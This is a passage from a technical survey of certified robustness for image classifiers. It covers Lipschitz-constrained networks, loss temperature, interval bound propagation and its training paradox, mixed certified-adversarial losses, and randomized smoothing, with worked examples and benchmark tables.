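ReLU causes a similar loss because it sets negative values to zero. For example, if a network with one hidden layer should compute |x| and both layers are limited to a spectral norm of 1, two ReLU neurons can produce at most |x|/2, which halves every certificate. GroupSort, the usual replacement, sorts its inputs in pairs. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and an output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines these into |x|.

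Brau and colleagues group methods for controlling the weight matrices by where the constraint acts. With a penalty, as in the Parseval networks described earlier, training must also minimize the classification loss, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal and the Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.

Parameterisation removes that risk by training an unrestricted matrix and using a fixed formula to convert it into one with a spectral norm of at most 1 before the layer uses it. AOL, which Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert introduced in 2022, adds up the absolute inner products of each column with every column, including itself, and divides the column by the square root of that total. For a matrix with two columns of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 between them, the total is 1.8 for each column, and the rescaling reduces the singular values from 1.34 and 0.45 to 1 and 0.33. Other formulas make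 the matrix exactly orthogonal but require more computation. The network has to apply the formula at every training step, although for most methods it can store the result once training ends.

The third approach changes the optimiser instead. The weights start out orthogonal, and each update moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, such an update is a small rotation. An ordinary gradient step in the same direction follows a straight line, so the updated matrix slightly lengthens every vector. For a rotation of 0.1 radians, the lengthening is 0.5 per cent, but after 1,000 such steps the matrix would stretch vectors about 145-fold. The exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation for large matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, replace it with the first few terms of its power series. For a rotation of 0.03 radians,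 an update with three terms lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. At the end of each epoch, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

This optimiser works on matrices, not directly on convolutions, which image classifiers use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. They therefore replace learned convolutions with shifts, which move some of the channels by one position in each direction, and use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels between shifts. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

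### Any boundary with a slope of 1

Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves its decision boundary unchanged, so requiring a constant of 1 doesn't rule out any boundary that an ordinary network can produce. Béthune and colleagues also give a direct construction for two classes using the signed distance function, where f(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

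A classifier that scores each input by its signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however jagged the boundary is. If two inputs lie on the same side, moving from one to the other changes the distance to the boundary by at most the length of the move. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their two distances add up to at most the length of that line. The Lipschitz constraint therefore limits how steeply the score changes without restricting the shape of the boundary.

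The existence of such a function doesn't prove that a network with constrained layers can represent it. Cem Anil and co-workers proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their proof limits the weights in a different norm. Béthune and colleagues concede that no such theorem covers the orthogonal matrices used in practice, though they had found no function that these networks failed to approximate. Brau and colleagues cite a later proof for ReLU networks with shortcut connections, which also covers only single-output functions.

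Random labels are a demanding practical test because a network can fit them only by memorising each image. Béthune and colleagues gave every CIFAR-100 training image a random label from 100 classes, then trained a small network with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 neurons and a normalised output layer. It reached 99.96 per cent training accuracy, but its certified accuracy on the same images was 38 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 2 per cent at twice that radius. With a loss that also rewarded larger margins, training accuracy was 99.8 per cent and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose to 91 per cent. Both networks had a test accuracy of 1 per cent, the same as guessing.

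A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can still fit its training set, and it can also overfit. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for a fixed Lipschitz constant, the lowest achievable training loss approaches the lowest achievable test loss as the training set grows. They also argue that, with a suitable margin, developers can make these networks as large as they like without risking overfitting. But their bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it gives no practical assurance for images.

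Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant can also reach high accuracy on new images. Prach and Lampert constrained every layer of one architecture to a Lipschitz constant of 1 and trained it on CIFAR-10 with two versions of a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a number t. With t = 0, shrinking all the scores a thousandfold leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favour large margins. The network reached 93.2 per cent standard accuracy and 0.0 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. With t = 0.1, the scores must spread well beyond 0.1 to lower the loss much. Standard accuracy was then 76.8 per cent and certified accuracy 61.7 per cent. The constraint was the same both times, so the 16-point drop in standard accuracy came from training for larger certificates.

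### Limited confidence

What the constraint does limit is how confident a classifier can be near its boundary. With a single score f and a constant of 1, |f(x)| can't exceed the distance from x to the boundary. The loss usually includes a factor τ, called the temperature, which multiplies the score:

loss(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))).

Most software sets τ to 1 by default. The classifier then assigns its prediction a probability of at most 0.62 for an input 0.5 from the boundary. With τ = 10, the limit is 0.993.

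A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't keep lowering its loss indefinitely by enlarging its scores. If two training examples from opposite classes are a distance D apart, their average loss is at least log(1 + exp(−τD/2)). For D = 1, this bound is 0.47 at τ = 1 and 0.007 at τ = 10. Béthune and colleagues prove that some function with a constant of 1 attains the lowest possible loss, so the divergence seen in unconstrained networks does not occur. They liken training an ordinary network to training a constrained one with τ tending to infinity.

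They blame the default temperature for part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a constrained network of only 0.4 million parameters. The right temperature depends on the pixel scale. A temperature of 1 with pixel values from 0 to 255 is equivalent to a temperature of 255 with values from 0 to 1, so temperatures from different experiments are comparable only if the inputs have the same scale.

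### The most accurate and the most confident classifier

A classifier with the highest possible accuracy must have the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, and no certificate can exceed the input's distance to that boundary. The signed distance function for this boundary reaches that limit at every input, so it gives the largest certificates possible at that accuracy and its proof gap is zero. Nobody can build this function exactly, because the Bayes boundary is unknown.

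At the other extreme, the designer maximises the average certificate, counting the certificates of wrong predictions as negative. With a single score, this means finding a function with a constant of 1 that makes the average of y · f(x) as large as possible. For equally common classes, the maximum is half the Wasserstein distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that one class's inputs would have to move to match the other's. A function that reaches the maximum is called a Wasserstein discriminator, after the part of a type of image generator that helps to measure how far generated images are from real ones.

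The discriminator can be a very poor classifier. Béthune and colleagues construct an example with 20 points from each class on a line. The negative points are at 0, 4, 8, ..., 76, and the positive points are at 3, 7, 11, ..., 79. The discriminator has to rise by 3 from each negative point to the positive point on its right. It can then fall by at most 1 before the next negative point, so its score climbs along the line and soon stays above zero. The values below are for a discriminator that starts at −2.5 and falls by 1 each time.

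| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Average of y · f(x) | Certified accuracy at radius 0.4 (%) | Certified accuracy at radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | 100 | 0.55 | 100 | 5 |
| Wasserstein discriminator | 55 | 1.5 | 55 | 50 |

Béthune and colleagues give 52.5 per cent as the best accuracy for a discriminator here, but this one classifies 22 of the 40 points correctly, or 55 per cent. With more points, the accuracy still approaches 50 per cent. The discriminator has a higher average than the signed distance function because its certificates are large for both right and wrong answers. At the last pair of points, it has a certificate of 38.5 for the correct answer and 35.5 for the wrong one, which adds 3 to the total. The signed distance function classifies both points correctly but adds only 2.

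Neither classifier is better at every radius. At radius 1, the discriminator has ten times the certified accuracy of the perfectly accurate classifier, although a classifier that always answers "positive" would do just as well.

### Temperature and margin

The temperature moves a classifier between these extremes. When τ is small, the loss is approximately

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f)) ≈ log 2 − τ · y · f / 2,

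with an error of about τ²f²/8. Minimising the average loss then means maximising the average of y · f(x), which is the discriminator's objective.

The same effect appears in how strongly each example influences training. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is proportional to the weight 1/(1 + exp(τ · y · f)). At τ = 0.1, an example with a score of size 1 has a weight of 0.475 if it is on the right side of the boundary and 0.525 if it is on the wrong side. Training gains almost as much from enlarging a correct margin as from correcting a mistake. At τ = 10, the weights are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so training is driven almost entirely by mistakes and examples close to the boundary.

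To see the effect on certificates, suppose 90 per cent of the examples are positive and lie at one point, and the other 10 per cent are negative and lie at a second point at distance 1 from the first. The next table gives the scores that minimise the loss among functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Temperature | Score at the positive point | Score at the negative point | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at radius 0.4 (%) | Certified accuracy at radius 0.7 (%) |
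|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.18 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 16 | 0.57 | −0.43 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At τ = 1, the best solution misclassifies the smaller group, and it classifies that group correctly only when τ exceeds 2.83. As τ grows further, the boundary approaches the midpoint, which maximizes the smallest certificate. No classifier can certify both groups beyond a radius of 0.5, and at those radii the highest temperature in the table performs worst.

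The margin m in a hinge loss, max(0, m − y · f), has the opposite effect to the temperature. With m = 0.4, the loss is zero once both groups have a certificate of 0.4. With m = 2, scores of 2 and 1 minimize the loss, but they misclassify the smaller group. If m is larger than any score the function can reach, the loss is never zero for any example, and the objective is again that of the discriminator.

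With more than two classes, developers often set the margin based on the radius they want to certify. Brau and colleagues give √2 · ε as a typical margin for a radius ε, which is 0.20 for a radius of 36/255 and 0.60 for 108/255. They also describe a cross-entropy loss that subtracts the margin from the correct class's score, so an example has a low loss only if the correct class leads every other class by more than the margin.

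Béthune and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to measure the effect of temperature. Their network had 1.6 million parameters, pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and they used no data augmentation. The attack in the last column is a standard search for ℓ2 perturbations.

| Temperature | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at 36/255 (%) | Certified accuracy at 108/255 (%) | Accuracy under attack at 108/255 (%) |
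|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Certified accuracy is highest at a temperature of 2 for the smaller radius and 0.5 for the larger one. Below 0.5, even certified accuracy at 108/255 declines, because the network misclassifies too many images.

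Most of the drop in certified accuracy at high temperatures comes from a wider proof gap, the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Raising τ from 2 to 8 lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 21 points but accuracy under attack by only 7. A Lipschitz constant of 1 limits how fast the score can change, but the actual rate can be much lower. At τ = 8, a two-class margin of 0.5 already reduces the training loss to 0.018, and a larger margin would barely reduce it further. Training therefore does little to increase the margin even where the boundary is farther away, and the certificate understates the network's robustness.

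The final temperature seems to matter more than the starting one. On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues trained one network at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, then gradually moved both to τ = 2. Their final validation accuracies were 77.5 and 77.2 per cent, and their predictions matched on 93.5 per cent of the images. Larger networks improved both accuracy and the average certificate, so the trade-off depends on network size.

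### Larger networks and more data

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, extended these networks to billions of parameters. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of AOL and of BRONet, a parameterised orthogonal network that Bo-Han Lai and co-workers introduced in 2025. A diffusion model produced the generated images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
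|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to robust overfitting on a small data set. Alternatively, the larger network may have moved along the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Béthune and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 also raised standard accuracy and certified accuracy at the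 small radius but lowered certified accuracy at the large one. Retuning the loss for the larger network would help distinguish these explanations. On CIFAR-100, however, which also has 50,000 training images, the same increase in size improved all four measures.

With generated images, the larger network did better at every radius, though this comparison is between 256 and 512 million parameters, not 64 and 256 million. The generated images mattered more than the architecture. They raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt and by 12 points for BRONet. When both used generated images, LipNeXt led a BRONet about a quarter of its size by at most 1 point on any measure.

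AOL's standard accuracy is 13.4 points below that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained on the same images, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 is 5.7 points higher. Brau and colleagues note that Prach and Lampert added a temperature to their loss to improve certified accuracy at large radii, so the loss, rather than AOL's layers, may explain much of the difference. A ranking at a single radius can therefore reflect the training objective as much as the architecture.

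The largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94 per cent of Prach and Lampert's ordinary network with eight convolutional layers, but it uses generated images and far more parameters. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can thus come close to ordinary accuracy on this data set, though it takes much more data and computation.

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. LiResNet, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, uses a penalty to limit its Lipschitz constant.

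| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
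| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two versions of the largest LipNeXt have the same architecture but different training settings, mainly the target radius in the loss. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered standard accuracy by 16 points. At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

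Larger networks still did better at the larger radius. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Standard accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy further. Brau and colleagues' later tutorial cites no newer image classifier of this kind.

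## The accuracy cost of bound propagation and randomized smoothing

Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant are most useful against ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, researchers usually calculate the range of scores that a network can produce around each input, a method called bound propagation. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies. Both methods reduce accuracy, bound propagation because it favours networks whose ranges are easy to calculate, and smoothing because it needs a network that can recognise images through heavy noise.

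### Intervals in a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds a lower and an upper limit for each value the network computes. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns input intervals with centres c and half-widths r into output intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

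Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ − h₂.

A positive score means the first class. For the input (2, 1), f = 3 − 1 = 2, so the classifier predicts the first class, which is correct. The table gives the ranges for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6.

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
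| x₂ | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₁ | 1.8 to 4.2 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2.2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| f | −0.4 to 4.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

IBP can't certify this prediction because its interval for f includes negative values, although the true score never falls below 0.8. The lower limit of −0.4 comes from subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁. These extremes can't occur together, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 1.4 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 2.6. IBP keeps only a separate interval for each neuron, so it can't account for their shared inputs. In this example it can certify radii up to 0.5, half the true limit of 1.

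*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this slack by tightness, the width of the exact range divided by the width of the IBP interval. For a network of two linear layers, the exact half-widths are |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. If both neurons in the example stay switched on, the score's exact half-width is 2r and IBP's is 4r, so the tightness is 0.5. With random initial weights and 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as the network gets deeper.

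### How training suits the network to the bound

Certified training with IBP replaces the logit margin in the cross-entropy loss with IBP's lower bound on that margin. In the example, the bound of −0.4 gives a loss of 0.91, although the true worst-case loss is only 0.37. A second network with a single neuron, f = ReLU(2x₂), has the same score as the first wherever x₁ is at least x₂, which covers most of the perturbed inputs. IBP calculates the second network's range exactly, as 0.8 to 3.2, so its loss is 0.37. Training on the bound therefore favours the second network, although it is no more robust than the first.

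That change is harmless in the example, but exact bounds usually restrict what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for two linear layers only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, meaning the sign of the product of the path's weights. In the first network, x₁ reaches the score along one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1. The two effects cancel, but IBP adds their sizes. If the layers have no zero weights and together map ten inputs to ten outputs, the designer can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix. If a task needs a pattern of signs that this restriction rules out, the network cannot have both full accuracy and exact bounds.

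When Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with IBP, the tightness of its IBP bounds rose with the training radius and reached 0.98. Adversarial training hardly changed the tightness. They also varied the depth and width of an IBP-trained network at a radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, but it kept improving as the layers were made wider. So IBP training loses accuracy partly by underfitting, whereas adversarial training shows robust overfitting.

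### The paradox of tighter bounds

Methods such as DeepZ and CROWN compute more precise bounds. They enclose each ReLU function between straight lines and trace the resulting bounds back to the input, which lets opposite effects cancel. If both neurons in the example are always on, these methods give f = 2x₂ exactly.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained and certified a network with each bound at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. In the table, hBox uses intervals only for neurons that might switch on or off, and CROWN-IBP applies CROWN to the final layer and intervals to the earlier ones.

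| Bound | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity to weights | Certified accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2 |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would never do worse with a strictly tighter bound, because any network certified by the looser bound is also certified by the tighter one. When training with a tighter bound gives worse results, gradient descent must be failing to find the better networks.

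One reason is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two identical neurons compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is their difference, which is always zero. When w is just below 1, the neurons are off for some inputs, so hBox uses intervals and gives a lower limit of about −2. At w = 1 the neurons are always on, so hBox cancels them and the limit jumps to 0. Below the jump the limit is −1 − w, so gradient descent raises it by reducing w, which moves away from the jump.

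The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how the bounds respond to changes in the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance t along a fixed direction, the IBP bounds change linearly with t, except at kinks where neurons switch on or off. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials in t. For three linear layers of 100 neurons with ReLU between them, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows degrees up to 60,000. That degree is a worst case, but ratios of high-degree polynomials can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

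IBP's looseness is not the reason it does well. When Jovanović and colleagues widened its intervals by 0.01, 1 and 5 before every ReLU layer, certified accuracy fell from 85.4 to 80.0 and then to 13.4 per cent. They also tried to make the tighter bounds smoother or less sensitive, but each change tended to damage another property, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP. Their explanation is well supported, but they couldn't measure how much each property contributes. A later paper, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), addresses the same optimisation problem by smoothing the loss.

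### Mixing attacks with intervals

The most successful methods still use IBP but rely on it less. SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and co-workers introduced, first runs an attack to find a damaging perturbation, then applies IBP to a small box around the perturbed input, with a radius of λε instead of ε. With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

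MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* by Alessandro De Palma and co-workers, averages the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss.

Suppose an attack reduces the logit margin to 1, while IBP gives a lower bound of −3. With two classes, the adversarial loss is 0.31 and the IBP loss is 3.05. If the IBP loss has weight α and the adversarial loss has weight 1 − α, the combined loss is 0.59 for α = 0.1 and 1.68 for α = 0.5. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls a loss expressive if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the upper bound as α goes from 0 to 1.

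For intermediate values of α, the training loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't invalidate the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. The verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, until the bounds settle every case or time runs out. Training therefore only has to make the network simple enough for this stronger verifier, even if IBP itself isn't exact.

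In their study of tightness, Mao and colleagues compare training methods that rely on IBP to different degrees, using a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R adds interval bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty. The accuracies reported for IBP-R come from an earlier publication.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Tightness at 8/255 | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
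|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, the loosest of the three certified methods also has the highest certified accuracy, so most of IBP's restriction on the weights is unnecessary there. At 8/255, the weak penalty has lower certified accuracy than the other two methods.

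The results at 2/255 resemble the strong form of Goodhart's law, with the IBP loss as the measure. Training only on this provable upper bound gives fewer provable predictions than giving it part of the weight. In a separate SABR experiment at the same radius, shrinking λ from 1 to about 0.4 improved both standard and certified accuracy. But at 8/255, SABR and IBP have almost the same certified accuracy, so the effect depends on the radius.

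Developers can also mix IBP with the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, vary this mixture and train on each image at the largest radius that IBP can currently certify for it. At 75 per cent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, their method doubled the average certified radius compared with using one radius for all images. This is probably because training at a fixed radius uses much of the network's flexibility on images that it can't certify at that radius.

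### Current accuracies against ℓ∞ attacks

Changing the mixing parameter trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so one pair of accuracies can't show which method is better. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore searched for the best combinations of the two that each method can reach. They ran 300 training configurations per method and data set and verified the best ones. They list two settings for each method, and the table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy. The version of CROWN-IBP used here gradually replaces CROWN bounds with interval bounds during training. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

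| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard / certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: standard / certified (%) | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: standard / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

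The mixed losses improve certified accuracy by eight or nine points at 2/255 and by seven to nine on Tiny ImageNet, and they also improve standard accuracy by a large margin. At 8/255 they improve standard accuracy by three or four points over IBP, a 2018 method, but do not improve certified accuracy. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues, like earlier researchers, used the test images to choose these settings.

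SABR can also reach 81.96 per cent standard accuracy at 2/255 while certifying 64.11 per cent, so near the best settings, gaining almost two points of standard accuracy lowers certified accuracy by only a third of a point. Learning from an adversarially trained teacher can also improve the trade-off. De Palma has the student imitate the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT uses the teacher's scores instead, which gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy in their tests.

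The standard accuracies in Mao and colleagues' *CTBENCH* benchmark help separate the accuracy lost by training for robustness from the further loss when that robustness must be provable. The same architecture reaches 91.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers this to 88.7 per cent at a radius of 2/255 and 78.7 per cent at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks are a further 9 points lower at the smaller radius and 25 points lower at the larger one. By contrast, on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, certified training reaches about 99.2 per cent and ordinary training 99.5 per cent.

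Different certified methods also tend to fail on the same images. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, all six methods in *CTBENCH* failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, there would almost certainly be no such image. Some inputs therefore seem hard for this whole family of methods, and switching to another training loss from the same family won't help much with them.

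### Certified against adversarial training

Certified networks often withstand attacks less well than networks without guarantees. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, trained the same architecture with adversarial training and with four certified methods, then attacked all the networks with AutoAttack. The table compares adversarial training with the certified method that had the lowest error under attack. That method was a faster version of IBP in the first row and COAP, which uses the same bounds as DeepZ, in the other rows.

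| Data set and attack | Adversarial training: standard error (%) | Adversarial training: error under attack (%) | Certified training: standard error (%) | Certified training: error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 radius 1 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | about 17 | 37.8 | about 34 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | about 15 | 29.8 | about 40 | 44.7 |

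Certified training has higher standard error in every row and higher error under attack in all but the first. COAP's results are also an exception to the paradox, because COAP uses the tightest bounds of the four methods. De Bartolomeis and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds do help against ℓ2 attacks and at small ℓ∞ radii.

They link the accuracy gap to unstable neurons, which some perturbations within the radius switch on and others switch off. In the opening example, h₂ is unstable at a radius of 0.6 because x₁ − x₂ can be negative. Bounds are much looser for such neurons. If the overestimated region crosses the best decision boundary, training pushes the network toward giving the same answer to inputs from different classes.

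De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared certified and adversarial training on points from two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with one class on each sphere. The gap between the two methods widened when they increased the perturbation radius or moved the spheres closer together. It also widened when they let the attacker choose from more directions, which made one more likely to point towards the decision boundary. In that experiment, the gap reached 25 points in standard error and 45 points in error under attack. Each change also increased the number of unstable neurons. But the researchers couldn't vary that number on its own, so unstable neurons may accompany the loss of accuracy without causing it.

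The study doesn't include the mixed losses, which have reduced the disadvantage under attack. In *CTBENCH*, SABR reaches 36.1 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about the same as the 35.9 per cent for standard adversarial training. But SABR's standard accuracy is 26 points lower, and EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reaches 42.5 per cent under attack.

### What interval analysis can represent

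The accuracy lost in practice doesn't reflect a fixed limit on what IBP can certify. In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved a universal approximation theorem for interval analysis. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds over every box in the region are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. So if a robust classifier has a continuous score with a positive margin throughout every perturbed region, some network gives the same answers and IBP can certify them.

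The same three researchers later proved an apparently opposite result. For any network that classifies just three suitable points, there is a true statement about its robustness that IBP can't prove. The difficulty comes from functions that both rise and fall, as a score must if a point of one class lies between two points of another. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Over the interval from −1 to 1, the true range is 0 to 1, but IBP gives 0 to 2 because it bounds each neuron separately and so includes the impossible case where both equal 1.

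The theorems are compatible. The positive theorem guarantees that for any tolerance fixed in advance, some network meets it, but once that network is fixed, the negative theorem guarantees that some statement needs more precision than the network allows. If IBP is wrong by up to 0.01 on one network, it may fail to certify a case where the smallest true margin is 0.001. Another network, probably a larger one, could reduce the error enough to certify that case but would fail on one with an even smaller margin.

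The second paper also shows that depth matters. For any positive radius below 1, there is a finite set of points spaced 2 apart that IBP can't certify with any network that has one hidden layer. Jovanović and colleagues note that trained networks remain far from what the positive theorem allows. The theorem doesn't limit the network's size or show how to train it, so it gives no estimate of how much accuracy a practical network could recover.

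### Certificates from noisy votes

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, a base classifier labels many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If noise produces that answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

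radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies get the winning answer, the worst case is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, 2.33 standard deviations from the input. A perturbation of length 1 moves the input two standard deviations towards the boundary, leaving it 0.33 away, so the winning answer's share falls to 63 per cent. At length 1.16 the share reaches 50 per cent. Because the argument works for any base classifier, smoothing can certify networks that are far too large for bound propagation.

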